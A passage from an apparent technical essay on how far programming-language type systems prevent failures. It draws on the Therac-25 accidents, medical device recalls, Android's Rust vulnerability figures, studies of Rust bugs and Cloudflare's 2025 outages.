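fn prepare(p: &Prescription) -> ReadyMachine
```

Here one routine sets both the turntable and the beam. While the routine is reading an ordinary `Prescription`, safe Rust does not allow other code to change that prescription, so a correction has to wait or cancel the set-up. If the programmer gave the routine its own copy, the screen could show electrons while the machine prepared X-rays, which would be the wrong treatment, but with the filter in place. An assembly programmer could have followed the same plan by hand, but the type prevents a colleague who later adds an editing feature from breaking the plan without noticing.

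### A counter that wrapped to zero

The last overdose, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. The patient should have received 86 rads in total but may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

While the machine was getting ready, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Another task checked the position of the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. The variable was one byte long, so adding 1 to its maximum value of 255 returned it to 0, and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator, who had been using the mirror to position the patient, gave the "set" command just as the program skipped a check. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror still in its path.

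A course handout from NYU (2010) reduces this fault to a single loop with no simultaneous tasks, and argues that concurrency was not the real problem. If so, Rust's rules about sharing memory are beside the point, and what matters is how a language treats 255 + 1:

| Type of the variable | Result of adding 1 to 255 |
|---|---|
| One byte in assembly language | 0, and the program skips the check |
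| Ada, `range 0 .. 255` | An exception |
| Ada, `mod 256` | 0, because Ada defines this type to wrap |
| Rust, `u8` | A panic in a debug build, 0 in a default release build |
| True-or-false type in Ada or Rust | None, because the compiler rejects the addition |

The true-or-false type is the natural choice for Class3, because the variable recorded the answer to a yes-or-no question and the program did not need a count of how many times the routine had run. AECL's repair had the same effect, since the corrected routine stored a fixed nonzero value on every pass. This is about as good a case for types as the accident literature offers, because the better type had no drawbacks and a programmer had every reason to choose it beforehand.

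The Ada range type would probably have worked too, because Class3 could overflow during an ordinary set-up, and the exception would have kept interrupting the developers until they dealt with it. On Ariane 501, by contrast, the number overflowed only on an Ariane 5 trajectory, which nobody tested. The Class3 developers might still have dealt with the exception badly, for example by declaring the variable as `mod 256`, which removes the exception and brings the fault back.

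### When a check fires during treatment

If a check fails during set-up, the program can keep the beam off until somebody finds the cause. If a check fails during treatment, the program has to switch the beam off, and an exception does not do that by itself. The Therac-25's software was responsible for ending each treatment, so if it had halted halfway through, the beam might have stayed on. The exception handler should cut the beam before doing anything else, and a circuit independent of the computer should cut it if the handler fails. Radiotherapy has the advantage that the machine is harmless when off and the patient can come back for the rest of the dose.

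A radiation therapy machine that detects a problem with the dose should stay off. At Tyler, the Therac-25 detected such a problem, displayed "Malfunction 54" and went into a "treatment pause", which the operator could end by pressing P. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed it, and the beam hit the patient a second time as he was getting up to find help. The previous year, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, an operator had resumed treatment four times while the display showed that the patient had received no dose. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

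After the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. The final set of corrections, in July 1987, was the first to require the operator to re-enter all the settings after any fault in the dose-measuring system. An overflow exception would have achieved very little if it had appeared as another numbered malfunction that let the operator press P to continue.

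The program should also save a record of the dose already delivered, though staff cannot assume that number is correct. The Therac-25's concentrated beam overwhelmed its radiation detectors, which then gave a low reading. The first Tyler patient's display showed 6 units out of a prescribed 202, an error that type checking would not catch because 6 is a valid value for a dose.

### The same fault on a machine with interlocks

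AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, and both machines had the same software error. After the error killed two Therac-25 patients in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for it in his Therac-20. He had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and certain sequences of edits triggered the error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

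Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 shows the value of hardware interlocks. The Therac-20's hardware had hidden faults in its software, so years of safe operation made the routines seem reliable. AECL unknowingly carried these faults into the Therac-25, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not even know that the newer machine contained Therac-20 routines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 10⁻¹¹. Using a typed language would not have corrected either assumption.

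The final corrections to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and another to keep it off unless the turntable was in position. AECL had planned a pulse circuit after the Tyler accidents but had not installed it by January 1987. An AECL manager told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the planned changes would have prevented the Yakima overdose, before anyone knew that a software counter had caused it. Replacing the counter with a true-or-false type would have removed that fault, but the pulse circuit also protects against faults that nobody has found. There may have been others, because the software errors behind the other three overdoses remain unknown.

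Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual because coding errors were involved at all. That is hard to reconcile with Leveson's later claim about requirements. She could answer that the Therac-25 had hardly any requirements to implement. An FDA reviewer complained of a lack of documentation on software specifications. IEC 62304, today's international standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to produce that documentation.

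### Counting recalls

Few device failures receive an investigation like this one, so for the rest, researchers turn to the FDA's public database of recalls. Manufacturers often leave a recalled device in use and issue new software or instructions. The FDA puts recalls into three classes, with Class I for those most likely to involve serious harm or death.

*Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2013) covers 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011. The researchers used language-processing tools to extract and cross-reference the records, then sorted the computer-related ones by fault, failure mode, device type and recovery action (Alemzadeh's group, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Computer failures caused almost 23 per cent of the recalls, and about 94 per cent of those carried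 a medium to high risk.

*Evidence-based clinical engineering*, a later study of health technology failures, counts 1,210 computer-related recalls and attributes 64 per cent of them to software bugs. That is about 770 recalls, or 15 per cent of all recalls in the set. This share is a generous rough upper limit on what a better programming language could have prevented, because "software bug" covers everything from an overflow to a missing dose limit. Wallace and Kuhn, who had earlier sorted software-related recalls by symptom and fault, thought the faults showed some need for formal requirements specifications, which a typed language does not supply.

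More recent studies have far more records but little more detail about the code. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* covers 43,100 recalls of devices that reached the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of these recalls, 9,639 (22 per cent) involved software-related devices. This group includes recalls for all 42 of the FDA's root causes, not just software faults, so a computer-controlled pump recalled for a cracked casing could be among them.

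Six of the 42 causes concern software directly, including software design, software change control, software deployment and software in the use environment. Types can do little about a technician who installs the wrong version or a hospital network that the designers did not expect. Types can help with some "software design" faults, but that category is extremely broad. The FDA's database lists it as the cause of both a glucose meter fault that sent wrong results to patients' records and a heart pump fault that could delay the alarm for a blocked line.

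The same study found 162 recalls among the 878 devices that use artificial intelligence or machine learning, with 17 different causes, three of them software causes. A model that misreads a scan usually still returns a diagnosis of the correct data type, so stricter types would probably not reduce these numbers much.

*A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* identified 72 direct causes in the most serious pump recalls, including 45 hardware failures and 17 software failures. The software failures appeared as unexpected shutdowns and communication errors. A memory-safe language could prevent a shutdown caused by corrupted memory. But if it responded to the memory error by stopping the program with a panic, the pump would still shut down unexpectedly, and the recall would go into the same category.

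*RecallRisk-BERT* (2026) trains a language model to predict a recall's severity and reported root cause from the text of its record. It also describes an earlier system that predicted the failure type of software-related recalls with about 84 per cent accuracy. Such tools could help regulators sort reports, but even a perfectly accurate one would only reproduce the official label.

### A heart pump that restarts

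Individual notices are sometimes more informative than the database. The notices for three devices recalled in 2025 and 2026 show what a reader can and cannot learn about the fault.

The Impella is a pump that takes over part of the heart's work. The FDA's *Heart Pump Controller Correction*, updated in June 2026, describes a software error that forces the pump's controller to restart. The error can happen when the patient has had almost no pulse for more than 80 minutes and the pressure in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, then changes suddenly. The screen goes black and the pump stops, and the pump can take up to 75 seconds to return to its previous level of support.

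The fault is rare. Abiomed's *Urgent Medical Device Recall (Correction)* (2026) reports eight complaints in 125,714 cases. But the restart threatens patients whose hearts have produced almost no pulse for 80 minutes, and they presumably depend on the pump most. Abiomed could not exclude a link to one death. In two other cases staff replaced the controller, which does not help because the replacement has the same fault.

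Abiomed attributes the restart to "an internal software error" and gives no further detail. Software written in a language like Ada or Rust might have behaved the same way if the error was a failed run-time check, but safe Rust would have prevented a stray memory access.

The controller restarts only while its program is calculating the pressure in the ventricle, which it does only above a certain level of support. The pump can evidently run without this calculation, much as Ariane 5 could fly without the alignment routine. If the routine had returned either a pressure or an error, the rest of the program would have had to handle a missing value. The designers could also have run the calculation separately from the pump control, so that a crash in one left the other working. Separation is the stronger measure because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the error.

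### A pacemaker's Safety Mode

Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have a battery defect that can trigger a fallback mode harmful to some patients. Variation in how the batteries were assembled can give them a high internal resistance. The voltage then dips when the pacemaker uses its radio, and the device resets. According to Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025), three resets within 48 hours put the pacemaker permanently into Safety Mode, which paces the heart at a fixed 72.5 beats per minute with settings that doctors cannot change.

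After three resets, the pacemaker enters Safety Mode, which uses fixed settings. This keeps many patients alive until surgeons can replace the device. In others, Safety Mode can mistake electrical signals from the muscles for heartbeats and withhold pacing. The rule that triggers it is simple and well typed, but a weak battery can cause three resets in a pacemaker that would otherwise work normally, and the fixed settings do not suit every heart.

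In August 2025 the company released software that tests the battery daily and turns off the radio link before the voltage can cause resets. It worked in most situations but had two faults of its own:

- It did not turn off the brief automatic wake-ups that start a remote monitoring session. These use little power, but as the battery deteriorated they could still trigger Safety Mode.
- If a magnet was near the pacemaker, the software could misread the test and turn off the radio link on a healthy device.

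The first is a logical oversight that types might have exposed. If the program had listed every use of the radio in one type, as the `Pump` definition lists a pump's states, the Rust compiler would have rejected a shut-off routine that left out the wake-ups. The programmer could still have marked the wake-ups as harmless because they use so little power.

The second case is an abstraction mismatch, because the program treated a measurement as if it depended only on the battery when it also depended on the magnet. The misreading cannot occur if doctors have switched off the pacemaker's response to magnets, which suggests that this response disturbed the test. A type could record whether a magnet was present for each measurement, but only after an engineer had realised that it mattered.

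New software in March 2026 corrected both faults and a third that the company had found itself. The FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* lists four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem by then. The problem arose mostly from battery manufacturing, which no programming language could have changed.

### The right result in the wrong record

Nova Biomedical has announced two software faults in its StatStrip hospital glucose meters within two years. The FDA's *Glucose and Glucose/Ketone Meter Correction* describes the first. If a nurse opened the screen of old results while the meter was still sending a new one, the meter could send an incorrect result to the patient's record. Nova told hospitals that they probably could not find and correct the wrong entries.

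As in the Therac-25's editing fault, something the user did on the screen interfered with a task already under way. If the review screen overwrote the data the meter was sending, Rust's ownership rules would have been a good defence. The notice is also consistent with other explanations, such as a routine that picked the wrong entry from a list.

Nova announced the second fault in July 2026. When a nurse scans a patient's barcode, the previous patient's details may stay on the screen, and if the nurse accepts them, the new result goes into the previous patient's record (FDA's *Nova Biomedical® Announces Global Medical Device Correction for StatStrip® Glucose Hospital Meter* (2026)). A doctor might then give insulin to a patient who does not need it. The measurement is accurate, and Nova Biomedical's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2026) reports no serious harm. According to Ohio State Labs'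 *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), Nova had received 24 customer reports.

Two patients' identity numbers have the same type, so a compiler accepts either. A stricter design could make each scan destroy the previous patient's session and create a new one, which the nurse would have to confirm before the meter accepted a blood sample. Rust's ownership rules could stop other code from using the old session, which would help if the program had kept it by mistake, but not if the scanner had failed to read the new barcode and the screen had received nothing to replace the old name. In its July notice, Nova said it was working on new software and asked staff in the meantime to compare the screen with the patient's identification after every scan.

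### What the records leave out

None of these notices names a programming language, so they cannot show whether devices with software written in Ada or Rust have fewer recalls. The official causes are often too vague to help. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found 27 root causes with overlapping names, such as "device design" and "component design", and concluded that the manufacturers' published reasons usually added little clinical insight. Researchers also select recalls in different ways. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* searched the stated reasons for the word "software" and then checked whether the software itself was at fault. This method misses any software fault described in other words.

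Recall counts are also a poor measure of the number of faults. The Accolade battery has led to three recalls since December 2024, two of which involved software meant to address the first. Other faults take a long time to enter the database. In July 2026, the Chinese manufacturer BMC Medical told the FDA, after the fact, about a recall of 20,160 breathing devices with defective firmware, which it had not reported to customers (FDA's *BMC Medical Co., Ltd. Recalls Luna G3 APAP (Model LG3600)* (2026)).

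The most serious gap in recall records is that they omit faults corrected before they could reach a patient. If a compiler had rejected the line that added 1 to Class3, the programmer would have changed it quickly and nobody would have reported it to the FDA. The records therefore can include faults that type checking missed, but not those it caught. Estimating how many faults type checking catches requires examining the code itself, preferably by comparing similar programs written in different languages.

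## Failure records of software written in Rust

Google can come close to comparing Rust with C++ in Android, its phone operating system, where its engineers now add about as much new code in one as in the other. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The count covers Google's own and third-party code in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities had already dropped from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

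Rust accounts for only part of this decline. Google (2024) explains that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that they have a half-life because engineers find and fix them as the code ages. When Google wrote less new C++, its remaining C++ grew older and safer.

Vulnerability density allows a more direct comparison of the languages. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. A rate based on a single event is uncertain, but even if the true Rust rate were five times higher, the C and C++ rate would still be a thousand times greater. People have also had longer to search the C and C++ code, but nearly all the Rust is new, and vulnerabilities concentrate in new code. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a factor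 of a thousand.

The one vulnerability in Android's Rust code was a buffer overflow in an unsafe part of the image library CrabbyAVIF. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator had surrounded the buffer with inaccessible memory pages, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silent corruption. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is inside `unsafe` blocks. Counting those lines alone, the rate is 5 vulnerabilities per million lines, still a two-hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

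Google's engineers withdraw medium and large changes after submitting them about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++. Engineers withdraw changes for many reasons, so Rust may prevent more than memory errors. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, but it did not assign languages to components at random, so some of the difference may come from the components themselves.

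### Unsafe code behind safe interfaces

*Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined 186 memory-safety bugs reported in Rust software up to the end of 2020. All but one required unsafe code. The exception was a compiler bug. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026) studies such bugs in detail, and a later section discusses them.

Qin, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding and Detecting Real-World Safety Issues in Rust*, found that all but one of 70 memory bugs involved unsafe code. The exception dated from Rust 0.3, and today's compiler would reject the code. But the mistake was often outside the unsafe lines. In 17 of the 21 buffer overflows, safe code calculated a size or position that was wrong but still well typed, and unsafe code then used it.

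Rust also lets a programmer wrap unsafe code in a function that others can call without writing `unsafe` themselves. The compiler relies on the programmer to make the function safe for every input, and some of these functions are not. *UnsafeChecker* (2026) scanned more than 100,000 crates (Rust packages) and confirmed 114 bugs of this kind in 83 of them. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) used AI agents to audit 19 crates, most of them interfaces to libraries in C or similar languages. The agents found 213 instances of undefined behaviour, and a program with no unsafe code of its own could trigger 191 of them.

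A device maker that bans `unsafe` from its own code still depends on how other programmers used `unsafe` in the crates it imports. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) counts over 900 entries in the public RustSec advisory database, of which at least 230 are memory-safety bugs in unsafe code.

### Panics, overflows and deadlocks

Qin and colleagues also examined 110 bugs that made Rust programs panic. The programs included a browser engine, two operating systems, a database and a blockchain client. All but three of the bugs were in safe code.

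| Cause of the panic | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| `unwrap` or `expect` on an error or missing value | 39 | 35% |
| Arithmetic, mostly overflow | 32 | 29% |
| Failed assertion, or code marked as unreachable | 18 | 16% |
| Index out of bounds | 12 | 11% |
| Other, mostly endless recursion | 9 | 8% |

Heavily used crates still contain panic bugs. *PanicFI* (Ni, Feng and colleagues, 2024) collected 102 panic bugs from the 500 most downloaded crates, and 71 of them were in the top 100, probably partly because popular crates have more users to report problems.

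One of the overflows was in Tock, an operating system for small embedded devices. This line converts a time in microseconds, `us`, into ticks of a hardware timer:

```rust
let reload = tenms * us / 10000;
```

Suppose the timer ticks 16 million times a second, so that `tenms`, the number of ticks in ten milliseconds, is 160,000. If a program asks for an interval of 27,000 microseconds, the product of the two numbers is 4.32 billion, slightly more than a 32-bit unsigned integer can hold. A debug build panics, which is how the table lists this bug. A default release build wraps the product around without warning and sets the timer to 2,503 ticks, so it goes off after 0.16 milliseconds instead of 27.

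Qin and colleagues found 100 concurrency bugs in Rust software, although Rust's designers advertise "fearless concurrency" and the compiler rejects programs in which one thread changes data while another uses it unprotected. In 59 of the bugs, all in safe code, a thread got stuck. In the other 41, every thread finished but the result was wrong, and 25 of these were also in safe code.

Half of the stuck threads were waiting for a lock that they already held. A lock lets threads take turns with shared data. Rust releases it automatically when a particular value goes out of scope, so programmers cannot forget to, but the moment of release is hard to see. In the database TiKV, a function took a lock to read data at the top of a block, then tried to take it again inside the block to change the data. The first lock lasted until the end of the block, so the second attempt waited forever.

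In a blockchain client written in Rust, a function was supposed to issue only one seal at a time. It checked a flag and, if the flag was off, switched it on and issued the seal. If two threads checked the flag before either switched it on, both would issue a seal. The compiler accepted the code because the check and the switch were each properly protected.

Qin and colleagues searched specifically for these kinds of bug, so their totals do not show how common each kind is among all faults in Rust programs. *Beyond Memory Safety* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead examines 790 bug fixes from ordinary development work on six Rust projects and the standard library, and groups the bugs into 15 categories of root cause.

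### An audit of Ubuntu's basic commands

A recent security audit shows logic errors in Rust code in more detail. In 2025 Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, switched to a Rust rewrite of coreutils, the basic commands that copy, delete and sort files. Ubuntu hired the security firm Zellic to examine the rewrite, and its *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues. Coopersmith's *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (2026) notes that seven of the 73 issues found in the first round were critical.

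Forty-four issues from an audit of the Rust version of coreutils received entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The Rust consultancy corrode read them all and reports in *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* that none was a buffer overflow, a use of freed memory or a data race. GNU coreutils, the older C version, has had several memory bugs in recent years, including an overflow in `unexpand` fixed in 2025. corrode concedes that the audit may have missed memory bugs in the Rust version.

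*uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) lists the official CVE descriptions. Funk works on the GNU version, so he has a stake in the comparison, but he did not write the descriptions. At least ten of the 44 concern a gap between two operations on the same file. For example, the `install` command deleted an old file and then created a new one at the same path. In between, another user could put a link there to the system's password file, and `install` would overwrite that file. This is an abstraction mismatch, because the program held one unchanging `Path` value while the file it referred to had changed.

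At least four more failures come from treating raw bytes as text. Rust's ordinary text type accepts only valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding, but Linux file names and file contents can contain bytes that are not valid UTF-8. `comm` replaced invalid bytes with a placeholder character and continued, which corrupted its output. `sort` panicked on file names that contained such bytes.

A small change to the types would have caught at least one of the 44 failures. The `id` command looked up a user's name with a group's number. The code stores both numbers as plain integers, and giving them distinct types, like `Meters` and `Miles`, would have made the compiler reject the line. It is much harder to think of a type that would have prevented the failure in `chmod`, which reported success whenever it changed the last file on its list, even if it had failed to change earlier ones.

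These results come from a search for security holes, so they underrepresent harmless mistakes, but they show what experienced auditors find in a sizeable Rust program once memory errors are eliminated. Ubuntu kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in its April 2026 release.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between many websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and passing on other traffic. In late 2025 the company was moving customers from an older proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one written in Rust. Both were in use on 18 November when a bad file reached the whole network, so we can compare how the two programs handled the same fault.

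The file listed "features", the characteristics of a request that a machine learning model uses to estimate whether it comes from a person or a bot. Cloudflare (2025) describes the sequence:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of some underlying tables.
2. A program that built the feature file asked the database for the columns of a certain table, without saying which database it meant. It now received the columns of the underlying tables as well.
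3. The file normally listed about 60 features. With the duplicates it listed more than 200.
4. The proxy had set aside memory for at most 200. The new proxy's code checked this limit and returned an error.
5. The code that received the error called `unwrap` on it. The program panicked, and visitors got an error page.

Step 2 is another abstraction mismatch. The query had always returned the columns its user could see, but the program treated them as the model's features. The two lists were the same until the permissions changed.

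In step 5 the Rust compiler had already done what it could. The loading routine returned a `Result`, so the programmer had to deal with a possible error before using the features. Much simplified, the code did so like this:

```rust
let features = load_features(&file).unwrap();
```

The following would have passed the compiler just as easily and kept the previous list in use:

```rust
let features = match load_features(&file) {
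    Ok(new) => new,
    Err(_) => last_good,
};
```

A stronger type could have helped earlier, in the program that built the file. If that program had stored the features in a structure that holds each name only once, the duplicates might have been removed before the file was sent out. An engineer would have had some reason to do this, since a feature list doesn't need duplicates. A refinement type for "at most 200 features" would have changed little, because the file, like the pump's drug concentration, came from outside the program that read it and needed a run-time check anyway.

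The older proxy showed no errors, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away many real people, while those who did not use the score noticed nothing.

The outage was hard to diagnose because the network kept recovering and failing again. A new file was generated every five minutes, and only part of the database had the new permissions, so some files were good and others bad. The team suspected an attack. Engineers then restored an old file by hand, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

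### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, the older proxy failed but the Rust one did not. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers were rushing to deploy protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a tool for building websites. An internal testing tool was incompatible with the change, so they turned the tool off with a "killswitch", which disables a rule across the network within seconds. They had never used the killswitch on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules.

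The killswitch correctly skipped the rule. Then a piece of code in Lua, a language that checks types only while the program runs, tried to collect the results:

```lua
if rule.action == "execute" then
  rule.execute.results = results
end
```

The rule's action was still "execute", but `rule.execute` did not exist because the rule had not run. Lua raised an error because of this mistake, which had been in the code for years. Websites that accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic returned error pages for about 25 minutes.

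Cloudflare comments that languages with strong type systems prevent this type of error. That is true of Rust if the programmer lets the types do the work:

```rust
enum Outcome {
    Block,
    Log,
    Skipped,
    Executed(SubResults),
}
```

Here only an `Executed` rule has results, so code cannot read results from a skipped rule. A programmer could instead have stored the results in a field that may be empty and called `unwrap` on it, which would have caused the same outage. A line-by-line Java translation of the Lua code would compile and fail in the same place, because the field could be `null`. The claim therefore holds for languages in which absence has its own type, but not for statically typed languages in general.

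| | Newer proxy (Rust) | Older proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Panic, error pages | Kept running, every bot score zero |
| 5 December | No failure | Lua error, error pages |

Two incidents are weak evidence for ranking languages. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post on reliability, warns against reading much into outages that fall close together, since random events often cluster. The table does contradict the generalisation that typed programs stop with a visible error while untyped ones keep running and produce wrong results, because the older proxy failed in both ways within three weeks.

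### A loud stop or a silent wrong answer

During Cloudflare's outage on 18 November, the older version of its proxy, which failed silently, did less damage than the newer Rust version, which panicked. At about 13:05, engineers moved two important services, one for storing data and one for logging in, back to the older version, knowing that the same fault had a smaller impact there. The panics also slowed the network, because the systems that automatically collect debugging information about each unexpected error used a lot of processing power.

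For file commands, a hidden error is more harmful than a panic. The Rust version of `dd`, which copies data and is often used for backups, ignored the error when it could not shorten the destination file. It could then report success even though the copy still contained old data. A panic would have alerted the user before they needed to restore the backup.

A panic also has a security benefit. A Rust program that indexes past the end of an array stops before it can touch the wrong memory, so an attacker who might have taken control of a C program can at most make the Rust program stop. This is a good trade for a server with spare copies, but less so if a single bad input reaches all the copies, as the feature file did.

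An automated test detected the November outage three minutes after the first errors, and alerts detected the December outage in about the same time. A bot score of zero without any errors would presumably have taken longer to notice.

### Was `unwrap` to blame?

One criticism of Rust is that `unwrap`, a method with a short and harmless-sounding name, can stop the whole program. It accounted for 27 of the 110 panics in the study by Qin and colleagues. In Rust's defense, `unwrap` did what its documentation says it will do. The blog post *An FP Practitioner's Perspective on the Cloudflare Feature-File Outage* (debugndiscover) distinguishes between two uses of the method. If a programmer writes a list containing 443 and then searches it for 443, calling `unwrap` on the result is fine, because only a mistake in those few lines could make it fail. A programmer who calls it on a file from another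 system is assuming that the other system will always work correctly.

Rust programmers can find every use of `unwrap` in seconds, and in that respect it resembles the explicit "No Handler" that Peter Ladkin wanted after Ariane 501. Cloudflare's code contained an `unwrap` and went into service anyway, which supports Ladkin's own worry that examiners might skim over a "No Handler".

Perhaps the fault was an unenforced coding rule against using `unwrap`. Clippy, Rust's standard tool for spotting doubtful code, can flag every use, and *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) marks a translation down for using it in production code. Cloudflare now forbids it outside tests and build scripts. AI reviewers check all the company's code against this and other rules, and a person reviews any suspected breach. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) claims that if the rules had been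 in force, the code changes that caused both outages would have been rejected.

That seems too confident, because the ban as quoted covers only `unwrap`, which accounts for a quarter of the panics in Qin and colleagues' sample. Adding `expect` brings the share to 35 per cent. Most of the rest came from arithmetic, assertions and indexing, where no conspicuous word in the code shows that it could panic. corrode recommends turning on the warnings for these as well, which means far more warnings to deal with.

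Removing the `unwrap` might not have prevented the November outage either. Cloudflare's earlier plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identifies two places where the proxy could have handled the failure. The code that read the file should have fallen back on valid defaults, and the core of the proxy should have let traffic through when the bot module failed. A programmer could have followed the new rule and satisfied the reviewer by passing the error up to the core, but the core at the time would still have blocked visitors' requests.

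The deployment explanation applies to both outages, which each began with a configuration change. Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to its own staff and then to growing numbers of customers, and withdrew it automatically if errors rose. Configuration changes skipped these safeguards and reached the network within seconds. By spring 2026, the company had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration in stages too. This is the strongest of the remedies because it would have limited both outages even if nobody had foreseen either mistake.

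Cloudflare also reviewed what its critical products do when an input is bad. Where possible, these products now keep the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". Where that is impossible, each team must choose between "fail open", which lets traffic through with reduced checking, and "fail close", which blocks it. The company has begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so a bad change affects one group first.

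### From websites to pumps and aircraft

Any machine's designers must choose between those responses, but the right choice depends on the machine. Letting web traffic through without a bot score is a minor risk, but a radiotherapy machine like the Therac-25 should fail closed. A heart pump should neither stop nor carry on blindly. Keeping the last good value works well for a list of features that can be a day old, but the flight computers on Qantas flight 72 could rely on an old angle of attack for only 1.2 seconds.

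Staged release is less useful for a medical device than for a service like Cloudflare. Cloudflare handles so much traffic that a fault in a small share of it shows up almost at once, and the people affected can reload the page. The restart fault in the Impella heart pump produced eight complaints in 125,714 cases. A trial in the first 1 per cent of those cases would be expected to produce 0.08 complaints, so it would most likely have found nothing. Any complaint it did produce would have meant that a patient's pump had stopped.

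The evidence on memory safety applies more readily to safety-critical software because it depends on a property of the language rather than on how a company runs its servers. However, Android's figures count faults that an attacker might exploit, and there is no known rate for converting those into failures that hurt people. A pump with no network connection is exposed to few attackers, though a stray memory write can still stop it.

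Devices also need more code that deals directly with hardware, where unsafe Rust is hardest to avoid. In Qin and colleagues' sample, the two operating systems, Tock and Redox, had 25 memory bugs in 259,000 lines, while the database and the blockchain client had three in 294,000. The density was about ten times as high in the operating systems, but that ratio is only a rough guide because both were young projects and the counts depend on how hard people looked. Still, the software in an infusion pump has more in common with Tock than with a database, and its makers should not expect Android's rate of 0.2 per million lines without Android's reviewers, guarded memory and years of practice.

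## Measuring how many bugs types catch, in human and AI-written code

Android's vulnerability rates measure memory errors, which are only one kind of mistake. Researchers have tried to measure how type checking affects mistakes in general by adding types to code with known bugs, comparing public projects in different languages, and timing programmers on set tasks. More recent studies address similar questions about AI models, some of which now write a machine-checked proof along with the program.

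### Replaying old bugs

JavaScript, the main language of web pages, has no static type checks, but Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow let programmers add them. Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, used both to re-examine 400 bugs that developers had already fixed in 398 public JavaScript projects. For each bug they restored the code as it stood just before the fix, added types around the faulty lines, and ran the two checkers. One of their examples looks like this once it has types:

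```typescript
function addNumbers(x: number, y: number) {
    return x + y;
}
console.log(addNumbers(3, "0"));
```

Plain JavaScript turns the 3 into text, joins it to the "0" and prints 30. Once the types are added, both checkers reject the last line.

Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15 per cent. Given the sample size, the true figure is between 11.5 and 18.5 per cent. In 78 per cent of the 337 bugs that neither checker caught, the program did not do what it was supposed to do. The second-largest category was text with the wrong contents, such as an incorrect web address, which has the same type as a correct one.

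The researchers read each fix before choosing the types, an advantage no developer has. To avoid inventing types to fit the bugs, they allowed only types that also suited the corrected program. In code that already had types elsewhere, catching a bug took an average of only 1.7 extra words or symbols in Flow and 2.4 in TypeScript.

Gao and colleagues think 15 per cent greatly understates the benefit, because every bug in the sample had already reached a public code repository, usually after testing and review. Suppose a team makes 100 mistakes, and a type checker would catch 60 of them. Trial runs expose 50 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40, because a mistake like calling a function that does not exist tends to stop the program at once. The team fixes the exposed mistakes and publishes the remaining 40. A type checker would catch 10 of those, or 25 per cent, compared with 60 per cent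 of the original mistakes.

So types may save programmers a lot of work that does not show up in a study of public bugs. But the lower figure is more relevant to safety, because a bug that the team fixes before release does not hurt anyone.

The result also depends on the type system. During the study, Microsoft released a version of TypeScript that could give a value that might be missing a different type from one that is always present, as Rust does. That feature raised the number of bugs TypeScript caught from 38 to 60. Ada's ranges or F#'s units might catch more, but few of these projects had much use for units, and half had fewer than 1,750 lines of code.

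### Comparing projects on GitHub

In 2014 Baishakhi Ray and colleagues compared 729 popular projects in 17 languages, using the records of code changes on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error", and adjusted the counts for each project's age, size, number of changes and number of developers. TypeScript, Haskell, Scala, Clojure and Ruby had significantly fewer bug fixes than average, while C, C++, Objective-C, JavaScript, PHP and Python had significantly more.

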